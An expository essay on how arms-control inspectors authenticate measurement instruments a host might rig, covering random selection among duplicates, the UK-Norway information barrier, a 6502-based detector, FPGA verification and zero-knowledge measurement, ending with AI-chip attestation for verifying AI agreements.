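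To test AVNG, Russia made four plutonium sources and certified their mass and composition. A Russian institute measured the sources again by several methods. American specialists checked the institute's analysis of the data before relying on the certificates, but the measurements themselves were made in Russia.

The demonstration took place over three days in June 2009. The American observers could not enter the secure area, so they sat in a conference room elsewhere on the site with a telephone. Each afternoon they watched a video of the morning's work. They had several ways to check that it was genuine:

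- Each morning they gave the Russians an object that nobody could have predicted, such as an airline baggage tag, and then looked for it in the video.
- They telephoned requests like "smile and wave at the camera".
- They chose which plutonium source the operators would measure next.
- They asked for a calibration with an empty container, which failed, as it should have.

On the third day, the Russians filled in the grooves on one container so that the system would treat it as classified, and measured it in secure mode. They also opened doors, pressed the emergency stop and cut the power to see whether the system would shut down safely. Kondratov and colleagues report that the system showed the correct lights in every measurement and responded correctly to every fault.

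The results are good evidence that AVNG worked and that the video was real, but weak evidence against a hidden switch. The baggage tag could show when the Russians made the recording, but not what was inside the computers. The measuring computer still received the radiation data, so the host might have used that data to trigger the switch, for example by adding a trace of an unusual isotope to a container. Smith and MacArthur note that AVNG relied more on software to control access to information than earlier American systems had, so a monitor would have had more code to check against the installed program.

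Luke concedes that joint measurements of known plutonium were not the ideal way to authenticate the system. He still counts the project as proof that adversaries can develop an instrument together, though it took much too long. The experts met twice a year in the early stages and held monthly conference calls, but staff turnover, budgets and policymakers caused delays.

### The price of confidence

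Kouzes and colleagues expect the cost and time of authentication to rise nonlinearly with the confidence a monitor wants. Each gain in confidence costs more than the last, and no amount of money brings it to 100 per cent. Thron and colleagues similarly describe authentication as many layers of measures that add confidence but generally do not make it absolute.

Governments therefore have to decide how much authentication is enough. Pacific Northwest proposed a scale from 0, for an unauthenticated system, to 4, for the most assurance economically possible. It preferred level 3 for monitoring equipment and kept level 4 for cases where the value at stake justified the extra cost. Spending too little can also be wasteful, because a monitor that cannot establish that an instrument is credible has to trust the host's declaration about it. Geelhood and colleagues argue that it would then be much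 cheaper to trust the host's declaration about the container instead.

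## Random choice among duplicate instruments

The specialists who planned for Mayak valued random selection because it lets one side take an instrument apart without touching the one the inspection depends on. The United States and the Soviet Union had already included a version of it in a 1990 treaty. Under that treaty, the host made the choice and used it to look for hidden functions in equipment the monitor had brought.

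### The Threshold Test Ban protocol

The Threshold Test Ban Treaty, signed in 1974, limited American and Soviet underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons, roughly ten times the yield of the Hiroshima bomb. Seismometers abroad can estimate a test's yield, but the estimate depends on the rock under the test site. In *The Politics of Verification*, van der Vink and Paine (1993) cite a 1965 American test in Alaska with an announced yield of 80 kilotons, for which a formula based on tests in Nevada gave 300. They argue that analysts could correct for such differences well enough, but the American government preferred to measure large Soviet tests at the test site.

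To measure the strength of the explosion, the monitor lowered cables into a hole near the bomb. The cables tracked the shock wave as it spread through the rock, since a stronger explosion drives a faster shock. The host had good reason to worry that cables so close to the weapon might pick up signals that revealed something about its design.

The two governments agreed on detailed rules for this equipment in the 1990 protocol to the Threshold Test Ban Treaty. The monitor first had to give the host a full set to study, with electrical diagrams and operating instructions. The host had 45 days to approve the set or state in writing what it found unacceptable, and had to return the set within 50 days of delivery. The monitor could then submit a modified version.

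For each test, the monitor then had to bring two identical sets of the main measuring equipment, built to the approved specifications, in containers under its own seals. At the airport, the host chose which set the inspectors would use and added its own seals to those containers. The host could open the other set and examine it for up to 30 days with no inspector present, and then had to return it in the same condition.

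The rules for the sensing cables were stricter. The host mixed the items from both sets while the inspectors watched, randomly sorted them into two new sets, and chose one of those. The equipment rules call for randomness only here. Elsewhere they let the host choose, which is just as good if the monitor cannot guess the choice. The host could also cut up to 150 metres of cable from the set it was examining and check, without damaging the cables in the other set, that they had the same construction.

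The inspectors could accompany the chosen set to the test site and check their seals on it. After the test, the host could examine that set too, again for 30 days without the inspectors present, and could erase its memories. The inspectors also made two identical copies of the recordings. The host picked one, and the inspectors left with the other.

This arrangement avoided most of the conflict over who examines an instrument last. The host privately examined one set of equipment, which the inspectors would not use at that test. The inspectors received the other set with their own seals intact, so they had much less reason to fear that the host had tampered with it. For some less important equipment, though, the protocol let the inspectors bring a single set, and the host could then spend 30 days alone with the items the inspectors were about to use.

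The host had another safeguard besides the random choice. Each cable from the hole had to pass through a device that cut off any signal unrelated to the yield. The host supplied these devices, using models both sides had approved, and it alone controlled them once everyone had left the area before the explosion.

### How much use the rules had

The United States and the Soviet Union tried the idea before the protocol existed. In the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988, each country measured one nuclear explosion at the other's test site. According to Strategic Study India's *In 1988, Soviet and American inspectors swapped places* (2014), the United States needed only one instrument trailer in Kazakhstan but flew in two identical ones because the Soviets insisted on picking one at random. An American statement kept by the Reagan Library (1988) expressed hope that the experiment had shown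 the method to be unintrusive enough for routine use.

The treaty and its protocol entered into force in December 1990. The following June, 23 Soviet inspectors arrived in Nevada to prepare for an American test called Hoya, which took place on 14 September 1991. According to the official history of the US On-Site Inspection Agency, hosted by the Federation of American Scientists, the last inspectors withdrew four days before the explosion and left their equipment to take the measurements. They returned to collect the data and sign the inspection reports.

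An earlier chapter of the history on the Federation of American Scientists website says that the Soviet equipment included tons of cable and metal tubing, and that the Americans had to inspect every item on its way to Nevada. Neither chapter describes the choice between duplicate sets, but the Americans very probably made that choice, since the protocol required two sets of the main equipment. *Operation JULIN*, a Los Alamos history page, also describes an American test in March 1992 as a "treaty verification test", but does not say who monitored it.

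The United States never measured a Soviet test under these rules. Van der Vink and Paine record that the last Soviet test was in October 1990, about seven weeks before the treaty entered into force. The Americans had planned to monitor a later test in Kazakhstan, but cancelled after President Gorbachev announced a moratorium in October 1991. The two governments therefore had very little experience with the procedure, and the Soviet or Russian side was always the monitor.

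START had a simpler, related procedure. Before inspectors first used their radiation detection equipment, they had to give the host one of each item except the calibration source. The host could buy or examine the sample. This requirement was in a text agreed in the Joint Compliance and Inspection Commission, the treaty's standing body for such questions.

### The Los Alamos procedure

In each of these treaties the monitor brought the instrument and the host examined a duplicate. A warhead measurement turns this around, because the host will probably keep the instrument under its own control and the monitor needs to know whether to believe it. MacArthur and colleagues proposed a procedure for this case in 2012:

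1. Both sides develop the measurement system together, and each keeps an identical reference copy.
2. The host certifies several copies, examining each as privately and as thoroughly as it likes.
3. The monitor randomly selects one copy for the measurement and at least one more to take home. The rest go into storage under both sides' seals as spares.
4. The monitor examines the copies it took home.
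5. Both sides test the selected copy at the host's site.
6. They use it to measure the declared item.

The host is the last party to have private access to the copy that measures the warhead, so it can be sure that nobody has added a transmitter. The monitor gets unlimited private access to a different copy and can even cut it in half, because that copy will never go near a warhead and so will never hold any secrets. The monitor can learn something about the copy in use from this inspection because the host, when it had private access to all the copies, did not know which one would measure the warhead and which one would be inspected.

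The plan also moves the examination away from the host's site, where time is short and guards are watching, but the equipment still has to be authenticated. Two years earlier, in *Random Selection as a Confidence Building Tool*, MacArthur, Hauck and colleagues complained that people often treat random selection as a panacea. They argued that it makes time and access easier to arrange, but makes it harder to be sure that nothing has changed since the selection.

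The joint test in the fifth step is meant to catch some problems the examination cannot, such as a detector damaged on the way to the site. The natural test, measuring a source whose properties are not available to the system in advance, is difficult because the sources would be several kilograms of plutonium in a building the host controls, and the host would know which one was in the machine. MacArthur and colleagues suggest a pulse generator that imitates the detectors' signals, which could test everything except the detectors. They had not worked out the details and knew of no comprehensive study of what on-site testing a host might allow.

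### Why custody must be unbroken

The monitor learns nothing from the examination if someone can swap a copy after the selection. A host that has rigged all ten copies could slip a clean one into the crate that the monitor is taking home, and the monitor would find nothing wrong. Or the host could present ten clean copies and replace the one chosen for the measurement with a rigged one the night before.

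The monitor therefore has to protect the copy it takes home until that copy arrives, and the selected copy until the measurement. Protecting the selected copy is much harder, because it stays in the host's building, which in a large country may be far from the border. The host also has to maintain custody of each copy from certification until the inspection, or certify it again.

This task was easier under the test ban protocol, because inspectors could travel with the sealed equipment and had exclusive control of it from when they received it at the test site until they handed it back. At a warhead site, the monitor would probably have to rely on seals, cameras and tamper-indicating enclosures. If Vavrek and colleagues are right that a state can defeat most seals when it has time alone with the equipment, the time between selection and measurement should be as short as possible. The examination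 at home can take much longer, and even finish after the measurement, since a rigged copy is still evidence of cheating when it is found late. If an instrument stays at the site for years, the original selection provides less assurance about it with every month it spends in the host's keeping.

### Cost and lack of practice

Ten copies of a room-sized measurement system would be very expensive, and someone would have to guard and track them all. MacArthur and colleagues warn that random selection can become cumbersome if the parties carry it to extremes, and that nobody has properly weighed the extra confidence against the cost. They concede that although specialists often invoke the technique, "the operational practicalities are not well understood". In a presentation slide, they describe the selection itself as only a small part of what the technique involves.

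They were writing about warhead measurements, and nobody had tried the whole sequence for those. They thought AVNG had partly demonstrated the first step, joint development.

In a 2010 paper, MacArthur and colleagues suggest building the system from modules. A neutron detector, for example, could consist of six identical plastic slabs with the detector tubes inside, and the monitor could take home a slab or two, leaving the rest of the machine in place. Small modules are cheap to duplicate and easy to ship. They can be fairly complicated, because the monitor has plenty of time to study them in its own laboratory. But the team advises against making them too small, because inspectors could lose track of them during the selection.

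### What reciprocity and the veto can do

The Los Alamos specialists expect the process to stay fair because each side will be both host and monitor, and each can refuse an instrument it dislikes. The test ban protocol contained both incentives. Its rules applied equally to the two countries, so American negotiators who wanted a long private look at Soviet equipment had to allow the Soviets the same. The host could veto equipment, but only for reasons of intrusiveness, containment, safety or security, and it had to specify the offending characteristics so that the monitor could change them.

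Without such limits, a veto favours the host, because if the two sides cannot agree on an instrument, the host's secrets stay safe and the monitor learns nothing. The monitor can credibly threaten to refuse only if the host would lose something it values when the agreement fails.

Reciprocity also works best on behaviour the other side can see, such as delaying a shipment or taking the full 30 days over a simple cable. A host that installs a hidden switch does not expect anyone to find it, so it has little reason to fear retaliation in kind. To deter the host, the monitor needs a decent chance of finding the switch.

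### The odds for a cheat

How good that chance is depends on a few numbers. Suppose the host presents *N* copies and has altered *k* of them. The monitor uses one and examines *m* others, and for the moment assume that its examination never misses an alteration. The cheat works if the copy in use is an altered one and all the examined copies are clean. The probability is

(*k*/*N*) × C(*N* − *k*, *m*) / C(*N* − 1, *m*)

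where C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* things from *a*. The first part, *k*/*N*, is the chance that the monitor happens to use an altered copy. The rest is the chance that all *m* of the examined copies then come from the *N* − *k* clean ones.

If two of ten copies are altered and the monitor examines three, this gives 2/10 × 56/84, or about 13 per cent. The table shows the host's other options. "Caught" means that the monitor examines at least one altered copy. In the remaining cases the monitor uses a clean copy and finds nothing.

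| Altered copies out of 10 | Cheat works, 3 examined | Caught, 3 examined | Cheat works, 1 examined | Caught, 1 examined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 30% | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 13% | 53% | 18% | 20% |
| 3 | 13% | 71% | 23% | 30% |
| 4 | 10% | 83% | 27% | 40% |
| 5 | 6% | 92% | 28% | 50% |

By examining three copies instead of one, the monitor cuts the host's best chance of cheating successfully by about half, from about 28 per cent to 13.3 per cent. The host does best by altering five copies if the monitor examines one, and two if the monitor examines three, though altering three is then almost as good (12.5 per cent).

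A host that minds being caught would probably alter just one copy. If the monitor examines three copies, it would catch the host three times as often as the cheat worked, so cheating is worthwhile only if being caught would harm the host less than a third as much as success would benefit it. Altering more copies would worsen the host's odds. This is a fairly strong deterrent for a government that values the treaty at all.

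If the host alters one of ten copies, the chance that the monitor will use that copy is one in ten, however many of the other nine the monitor takes apart. Examining more copies raises the host's risk of being caught, but the two sides have to build more copies to reduce its chance of success below 10 per cent.

The same formula applies to the test ban protocol, with the roles reversed and only two sets. If the monitor rigged one set, there was an even chance that the host would open it. If the host chose that set for use instead, the host could still examine it after the test, so a perfect examination would have found the alteration either way. But a hidden transmitter might already have sent out data by then, so the later examination was better at deterring leaks than preventing them.

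### When every copy has the same flaw

No real examination is perfect. Suppose that the monitor has only an even chance of recognising an alteration in a copy it examines, and that each examination is independent. With ten copies and three examinations, the host now does best by altering five, which succeeds about 23 per cent of the time, up from 13 per cent when examinations are perfect. If the host altered all ten, the monitor would miss the alteration in all three examinations one time in eight.

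But the examinations are unlikely to be independent. The same laboratory will probably use the same methods on each copy, and if those methods cannot detect a hidden switch in one copy, they will not detect it in the others. A host that altered all ten copies would then succeed half the time, however many the monitor examined. If the methods could never detect the switch, the host would succeed every time, and random selection would give no protection.

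Random selection even gives a skilled cheat a reason to alter every copy. Suppose, as before, that the monitor examines three of ten copies, and that its methods will reveal the flaw either in every altered copy or in none. The host then does best to alter all ten if it thinks the flaw has more than about a 15 per cent chance of escaping notice. Below that, it does better to alter two or three and hope that the monitor doesn't examine them.

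MacArthur and colleagues acknowledge in the 2010 paper that the technique depends on the monitor's ability, "or perceived ability", to validate a copy completely. They think complete reverse engineering of the hardware and software is possible with enough time and access. In their 2012 paper, they suggest checking only whether the copy exactly matches the documented design. This would expose a host that had swapped a component or added a wire, but it would miss a weakness in the design itself, because every unaltered copy would have it too.

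Joint development is supposed to address problems in the design, and the 2012 slides would also forbid either side from putting secret keys into the system. But both sides will still buy some of the parts, and if a manufacturer has built a hidden function into a processor, all ten copies will still match the drawings. The monitor can find the hidden function only by understanding the processor, which is much easier for a simple processor than for an AI chip.

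## Jointly built and deliberately simple electronics

A monitor who takes copies of an instrument apart will not find a flaw in the design without understanding the design. Researchers have tried to make the design easier to understand by having both sides create the instrument together, or by making it so simple that either side could check every part. Britain, which has nuclear weapons, and Norway, which does not, began the main joint effort in 2007. Their paper *The United Kingdom-Norway initiative* (2010) describes it as the first time a nuclear-armed and a non-nuclear state had attempted such research together.

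### The UK-Norway information barrier

The British participants came from the Ministry of Defence and the Atomic Weapons Establishment (AWE), which makes Britain's warheads. Four Norwegian research bodies took part, and VERTIC, a non-profit that studies verification, observed.

The two countries agreed on one design for an information barrier, and each built a prototype. A germanium detector measures gamma-ray energies, and an electronic unit compares them with those expected from the declared material, shows a green or red light and deletes the data. The unit runs on batteries and uses standard commercial components in separate modules that inspectors can easily check for unauthorised changes.

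The modules allow a small-scale form of random selection. Before a measurement, the inspectors can ask the host to replace any module and then examine the one that was removed. After the measurement, they could examine every module except the one that processed the data, presumably because it might still hold secrets. But a hidden switch would be most useful to the host in that module, so the inspectors would have to find the switch before the measurement.

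The partners tried the prototypes in June 2009 in a mock weapons laboratory in Norway. In the exercise, an invented nuclear state called Torland dismantled a bomb while inspectors from non-nuclear Luvania watched. Norway played Torland and Britain played Luvania, partly so that no British weapons knowledge would reach Norway. A cobalt-60 source stood in for the plutonium.

NORSAR's *Research into Nuclear Disarmament* (2012), from one of the Norwegian institutes, gives the fullest account. The inspectors used the barrier four times, saw a green light each time, and reported high confidence that the declared bomb had gone through the whole process. But the host supplied and operated all the equipment in the secure area, and the players assumed that both sides had already authenticated and certified it. The exercise showed that the barrier worked in the field, but not that inspectors could have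 detected a rigged one.

The inspectors did more to protect the seals, which the host also supplied. Shortly before using each seal, they added a blob of adhesive containing glitter, which set in a random pattern that the host could not easily copy. They photographed the pattern and later used their own software to compare it with a new photograph. This is a cheap way for a monitor to add its own identifier to a component supplied by the host. However, some of the seals peeled off the painted walls.

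### Losing sight of the seals

In December 2010 the partners swapped roles and moved to a low-security building on an AWE site. The organisers told the British hosts to put security first and be less helpful. The hosts refused to release building plans or explain how the weapon container was made, and limited each visit to four inspectors and 75 minutes.

The Norwegian inspectors again had to accept host-supplied seals, but won the right to select some at random. They took one set away and tested it to destruction. The hosts carried the other set in a clear plastic bag while the inspectors watched. Both sides still lost sight of the seals at points between their selection and their use on the container. Keeping watch over a measurement system for weeks would be much harder than watching a bag of seals during a one-day visit.

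According to the initiative's own slides, *The United Kingdom – Norway Initiative on the Verification of Nuclear Warhead Dismantlement* (2012), random selection "went some way to compensate" for the host supplying the equipment. The inspectors completed their tasks but had little confidence in the results.

The inspectors' confidence fell sharply between the two exercises, although they had not authenticated the equipment in either. Their confidence in 2009 was probably due in part to the helpful host. Norway and the United Kingdom's *The United Kingdom-Norway Initiative* (2015) warns that inspectors who get on well with their hosts may mistake trust in the people for confidence in the evidence.

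### From cobalt to plutonium

The partners next adapted the barrier to check whether the ratio of plutonium-239 to plutonium-240 exceeded an agreed threshold. In autumn 2012 they tested it at Dounreay, a nuclear site in Scotland, on plutonium samples of a few hundred grams with various ratios. They then improved the calculation and in 2014 tested the barrier again on internationally recognised standard samples.

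They also wrote the software twice, once in Ada and once in assembly language, to see which version would be easier to authenticate. Ada is fairly easy for people to read, but a compiler has to translate it into machine code. Assembly language is harder to read but corresponds almost instruction by instruction to what the processor runs, so the monitor has much less translation to check.

Publishing the method let outsiders look for mistakes. Reistad, Syed and colleagues (2019), in *Investigating the method of UK - Norway initiative Information Barrier*, reanalysed data from the plutonium tests. Their preliminary results showed some discrepancies in how the software fitted the gamma-ray peaks, and they thought the designers had paid too little attention to background radiation. They also studied whether other radioactive sources could spoil the result. Joint development had not caught these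 flaws in an honest design, and a dishonest partner might hope to add a weakness that looked like one of them.

Two larger problems remained. The barrier could confirm that an object contained plutonium of a certain grade, but not that the object was a warhead. The partners called this the "initialisation problem", and the host's documents about the bomb's history helped only a little. The inspectors in 2010 also knew too little about the building to be sure that the host could not falsify the detector's readings from outside, for example with shielding or a hidden source. The 2015 paper calls the barrier a research tool and says it would be challenging to use in a real inspection.

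The United States and Sweden joined Britain and Norway in 2015 to form the Quad Nuclear Verification Partnership. Its first exercise, LETTERPRESS, took place in 2017 at Honington, which ExchangeMonitor's *NNSA Touts Role in Multilateral Nonproliferation Program* (2017) describes as a former British weapons base. According to a Quad statement, participants tested how to track weapons in storage and transport, and how to check that a site's declaration was complete. In June 2022 the partners took equipment into Y-12, an American nuclear weapons plant, to study how the plant's certification procedures affected inspectors' ability to authenticate data. DSA, Norway's radiation safety agency, describes a later exercise at a disused Sandia facility with about 40 participants. The Quad has made the conditions more realistic, but no treaty has adopted an instrument it produced.

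### A processor from before the problem existed

In *Vintage electronics for trusted radiation measurements and verified dismantlement of nuclear weapons* (2019), Moritz Kütt, of the University of Hamburg, and Alexander Glaser, of Princeton University, instead proposed building the machine around a processor so old and simple that neither side could plausibly have rigged it. Glaser says in Princeton Engineering's *Vintage Apple computer system* (2019) that a host who owns the weapon, builds the machine and controls the room "can design a machine that always gives you a green light".

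Earlier designers had praised simplicity but seldom achieved it. The successor to the American system of August 2000 ran Windows XP, although the guidelines written for Mayak had rejected Windows. Karpius and Williams, in *Designing Minimum-Functionality Attribute Measurement Hardware*, similarly complain that most earlier systems treated authentication as an afterthought. Kütt and Glaser compare the hardware:

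| System | Main processor | Clock speed | Operating system |
|---|---|---|---|
| American demonstration, 2000 | Intel 386SX and 486DX | 25 and 66 MHz | ROM-DOS and Windows |
| Its successor | Intel-type (x86) | not given | Windows XP |
| UK-Norway barrier | ATmega2560 | 16 MHz | custom |
| First Princeton prototype, 2015 | Xilinx Zynq-7010 | 866 MHz | Linux |
| Second Princeton prototype | MOS 6502 | 1 MHz | Apple IIe built-in software |

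The 6502 is a microprocessor from the 1970s that ran many early home computers. It has 4,237 transistors, whereas a modern processor has billions. Its transistors are also large enough to photograph, and enthusiasts have used photographs of the chip to reconstruct its complete circuit and build a working replica from separate transistors. Kütt and Glaser think people may understand the 6502's circuit better than that of any other microprocessor.

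Its age matters at least as much as its size. A manufacturer in 1980 could not have designed a hidden switch for a warhead detector that nobody had yet imagined, running software that nobody had written. Random selection fails when every copy leaves the factory with the same flaw. Using old hardware is a good defense against this because it does not depend on the monitor's ability to find the flaw.

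### What the prototype measured

Kütt and Glaser used the processor in an Apple IIe from the early 1980s, with two circuit cards of their own design and a standard sodium iodide detector. The prototype compares its measurement of an object with a *template*, an earlier measurement of an object that both sides accept as genuine. Template systems can use simpler detectors than attribute systems, and they take minutes instead of hours. But the template is secret, and the monitor has to be sure it came from a real warhead. One way might be to measure a warhead that inspectors choose at random from deployed missiles.

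The computer records 262,144 gamma rays, which takes two to three minutes at the expected rate, and sorts them by energy into 12 broad bins. For each bin, it takes the difference between the measured count and the template's count, squares it and divides by the template's count. It then adds up the 12 results. If the template has 10,000 counts in a bin and the measurement has 10,100, that bin adds 1 to the total, which is typical of chance. A count of 10,500 would add 25. Two identical objects should therefore give a total around 12, and Kütt and Glaser arbitrarily set the limit at 100.

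They measured a cobalt-60 source 150 times, then added a weak caesium-137 source and measured the pair 150 times. The totals for the two groups were clearly separate, so the system could reliably tell them apart. In a comparison using other sources, its spectrum was essentially as good as a modern instrument's. The whole program is about 4,000 bytes, roughly the number of characters on two printed pages, so a careful inspector could read all of it.

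These results show that a 6502 is fast enough for the job. They are weaker evidence about real inspections, because Kütt and Glaser used small laboratory sources and did not measure warhead material, and nobody tried to cheat.

### Objections to old chips

6502s seem plentiful, since the present manufacturer estimates that total production may have reached ten billion. But the manufacturer still makes them, and a new chip lacks the advantage of age. The monitor would have to establish that each chip is old, either by trusting a date printed on the package or by finding a physical test of age.

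A host could also put a modern chip in an old package. The chip could imitate a 6502 perfectly in tests and still have room for a hidden switch. Kütt and Glaser suggest X-raying the chips at high resolution and comparing them with the known circuit. This should expose a completely different chip, but it might miss subtler changes. *Catching misreporting about ML hardware use, Part III*, a blog post by nacicankaya about verifying AI agreements, cites research in which altering the impurities in a chip's transistors created a hidden function. The change added no components and left the layout unchanged, so it was nearly impossible to see even with an electron microscope.

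The prototype also depends on parts other than the processor. A separate chip converts the detector's pulses into numbers, and a modern module supplies the high voltage. If someone rigged the converter, even a correctly working 6502 would compare false readings with the template. Kütt and Glaser propose a smaller computer without the rest of the Apple IIe and say that simple parts could replace the voltage module, but they do not say how to replace the converter.

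Kütt and Glaser also argue that a slow processor makes it extremely difficult to include a hidden switch in the software. This seems too strong, because a few instructions would be enough to show a green light whenever one energy channel had an unusual count. The shortness of the program is a better protection, because those instructions would be harder to hide in it.

The secret template must also be stored safely. Glaser (2018), in *Hardware Security at the Limit*, proposed keeping it on punched cards, whose contents both sides can control more easily than those of a memory chip. In a later version, Glaser would lay a mask over the cards to reveal agreed features, such as the total count in one energy range, and hide the rest.

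### Checking a chip stage by stage

A 6502 can count gamma rays, but more elaborate measurements need more capable electronics, so specialists at Sandia and AWE have worked on how to check more complex programmable hardware. *Authenticating Treaty Processor Systems* (Brotz, Hymel et al., 2016) compares types of processor by their cost and by how many functions they have that the task doesn't require. A custom chip can omit the many surplus functions of an ordinary processor, but it is expensive to make in small numbers.

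Sandia later compromised by using a *field-programmable gate array* (FPGA), a chip whose internal circuits the user configures after buying it. *Development of a General, Modular, Reprogrammable Information Barrier for Arms Control Applications* (Brotz, Polack and colleagues, 2023) describes a plan to use one FPGA-based barrier for many kinds of measurement, so that the two sides would not have to work out how to authenticate each instrument separately. But a host could also reprogram the FPGA, so the monitor must check what is loaded each time.

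In his 2019 paper, Brotz divides the checking into stages. For an FPGA they run as follows:

1. Both sides agree on a complete list of what the instrument may do. Anything not on the list is forbidden.
2. Engineers describe the circuit in a specialised programming language, and the monitor compares the description with the list.
3. Design software turns the description into a *netlist*, a list of components and the connections between them. The monitor compares this with the description.
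4. More software turns the netlist into the file that configures the chip, and the monitor compares the file with the netlist.
5. Before each use, the monitor checks that the chip contains the approved file.

The circuit board goes through a parallel series of checks, from the requirements to the circuit diagram, the layout and the finished board.

The last check in the list is an *exact comparison*. The monitor already has a trusted copy, and a difference of a single bit means failure. The earlier checks are *functional comparisons*, because a circuit description and a netlist are different kinds of document and cannot match bit for bit. The monitor must work out what each one does and whether the second does anything extra. This is much harder and leaves some doubt, and Brotz says many of the necessary tools do not yet exist. But once a functional comparison has succeeded, the monitor can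 use the result as the reference for any number of exact comparisons.

Sandia National Laboratories has also looked for ways to make the final check without reading out the chip's contents. Its 2019 patent, *Field programmable gate array bitstream verification*, describes adding a small circuit to the approved configuration. This circuit and an outside device each produce a sequence of outputs from a shared key, and the two sequences match while the chip is running the approved configuration.

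### Measuring how often the checks fail

Brotz would measure two rates for each functional comparison. *Sensitivity* is the share of honest designs that the method accepts, and *specificity* is the share of altered designs that it rejects. To measure specificity, researchers would take a trusted netlist, add or remove parts of the circuit, produce a board layout from each altered version, and count how often the method detects the change. One organisation could prepare the alterations and another look for them without knowing which designs were clean.

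Both rates have to be very high, because errors accumulate across the stages. Suppose an instrument needs six functional comparisons and each correctly accepts an honest design 95 per cent of the time. If the errors are independent, about 26 per cent of honest instruments will fail at least one check, and the two governments will have to argue about each of them.

A missed alteration is worse, because once the monitor accepts an altered netlist, that netlist becomes the reference for the next stage and later comparisons will show no discrepancy. Brotz allows for comparing an output directly with the original requirements, which could catch the alteration but is harder to do.

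The measured specificity may also be too optimistic. If a method catches all of 100 test alterations, it could still miss about 3 per cent of alterations of that kind. The test provides no such estimate for alterations that a hostile government has designed to defeat the method. None of the comparisons Brotz lists covers the internal circuitry of the blank chip as it comes from the manufacturer. They can establish that the host loaded the agreed design, but not that the silicon does only what its data sheet describes.

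### Measuring without recording the secret

An information barrier records the secret and then has to protect it. In 2014 Glaser, Boaz Barak and Robert Goldston proposed a measurement that would never record the secret. They borrowed the idea from cryptography, where a *zero-knowledge proof* lets one party convince another that a statement is true without revealing anything else.

In their method, neutrons pass through the object and leave countable marks, such as small bubbles, in an array of detectors behind it. Suppose a genuine warhead produces an average of 300 marks in one detector. The host secretly puts an average of 700 marks in that detector beforehand, and chooses the other starting counts so that every detector should end at about 1,000. The inspectors then see a flat image with no information about the warhead. If the object is a hoax that lets through more neutrons, that detector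 might end at 1,100.

The random scatter does not reveal the secret either, as long as the host draws the starting counts from the same kind of random distribution as the neutron counts. In that case, 700 plus 300 scatters around 1,000 exactly as 400 plus 600 does.

The host could still cheat by choosing starting counts that would make a fake warhead pass. To prevent this, it prepares two sets of detectors, and the inspectors decide at random which set goes behind the suspect object and which goes behind a warhead that both sides accept as genuine. If the host tailors one set to each object, there is an even chance that the inspectors will pair them as it hoped. After five rounds, each with new detectors, its chance of never being caught is 1 in 32.

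This method removes much of the conflict over who examines the equipment last. After a successful measurement, the detectors hold nothing secret, so the inspectors can count the marks themselves. The method also doesn't need a computer that sees classified data. But both sides still have to trust some equipment:

- The reference warhead must be genuine, so the initialisation problem remains.
- The detectors must respond to neutrons in the same way in every round, and nobody may swap them between the host's preparation and the inspectors' count.
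- The neutron source must behave the same way for both objects, and the objects must be in the same position.
- The host must be sure that no other device in the room is recording the neutrons, and that the inspectors cannot distinguish its marks from the new ones.

The last two conditions also matter to an honest host, because if the objects don't line up, the image will no longer be flat and may reveal part of the design.

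Other groups have pursued the same aim differently. Areg Danagoulian's team at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology scrambles the measurement physically, so that identical objects produce identical scrambled data. "You can hack electronics, but you can't hack physics," he says in I-Connect007's *For Nuclear Weapons Reduction, a Way to Verify Without Revealing*. That is true of the scrambling, but a detector still has to read the result, and someone could rig the detector. According to R&D World, a Sandia method called CONFIDANTE avoids loading secrets into the instrument beforehand and lets the monitor make the measurement in real time.

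### Whether anyone has built electronics that both sides trust

The blogger nacicankaya makes the sweeping claim that arms control researchers have tried for three decades to build mutually trusted electronics and failed. The post quotes an unnamed review, which found "no accepted method for proving the absence of vulnerabilities" in an electronic system.

People who have worked on the problem strongly support the quoted sentence. Kütt and Glaser wrote in 2019 that no viable system had appeared after thirty years, meaning one that a host would be willing to use on classified items and that also gave the inspector high confidence in the result. Delegates from 13 countries at a 2011 UK-Norway workshop widely accepted that jointly trustworthy systems still needed major technical development. In 2023 Brotz and colleagues still called authentication challenging and time-consuming for all but the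 simplest measurements.

Some of these writers were promoting their own solutions, which gave them a reason to stress earlier failures. The agreement is still fairly convincing because it includes laboratories that built the earlier systems and had little to gain from calling them inadequate.

Calling these projects failures overstates the evidence. No treaty has required inspectors to measure warheads through an information barrier, so governments have never had to decide whether one of these systems was good enough. The projects were mostly small, and some ended for political reasons, so it is hard to know how much better the electronics would be if a signed treaty had depended on them.

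Past treaties also did not require proof that an instrument has no hidden functions. The United States and the Soviet Union accepted CargoScan and a neutron counter without such proof because they could watch the equipment in use, compare its results with something else or open a canister. The UK-Norway slides state that complete confidence is unachievable and raise the question of how much is enough. Inspectors need more confidence in the equipment for a warhead behind an information barrier than they did at Votkinsk, because they have little evidence besides the indicator light.

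The post itself proposes that each side use its own chips to check the other's, instead of looking for a chip that both sides trust. Simple glass splitters would give each side a copy of the same optical signal.

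## Vendor-made AI chips as verification instruments

Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, has 80 billion transistors, about 19 million times as many as the 6502 processor in Kütt and Glaser's warhead detector. No government could check all of them. Some researchers still want inspectors to rely on such chips, because the chip that trains or runs an AI model is best placed to record how it did so.

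When vendor-made AI chips are used for verification, the host's own chips serve as the measuring instrument. The host buys them, uses them for its ordinary work and has them sign reports for the monitor. Under Brotz's rule, they would count as host-supplied, but the monitor would also depend on the vendor that designed them.

### How a chip reports on itself

A chip's signed statement of its identity and software is an *attestation*. The process usually runs like this:

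1. During manufacture, the chip receives or generates a private key, its device key. The vendor signs a digital certificate for the matching public key. (This has nothing to do with the host's certification of an instrument.)
2. When the chip is switched on, a small program in its permanent memory checks that the vendor has signed the next program, and refuses to run it otherwise. That program checks the one after it, and so on. Engineers call this *secure boot*.
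3. At each step the chip computes a fingerprint of the program, a short number that changes if anyone alters a single bit.
4. The monitor sends a random number, and the chip signs it together with the fingerprints. The random number stops the host from replaying an old report.
5. The monitor uses the vendor's certificate to confirm that a genuine chip signed the report. It then compares the fingerprints with *reference values*, the fingerprints of approved software, which normally come from the vendor.

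This identifies the chip's system software but not the work it is doing. *Confidential computing* adds a protected area where an agreed program can run on encrypted data. *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, by Mauricio Baker and colleagues, explains how several parties can use it together. The parties inspect the program beforehand, and each supplies encrypted data that the hardware releases only to that program. The chip then signs the result.

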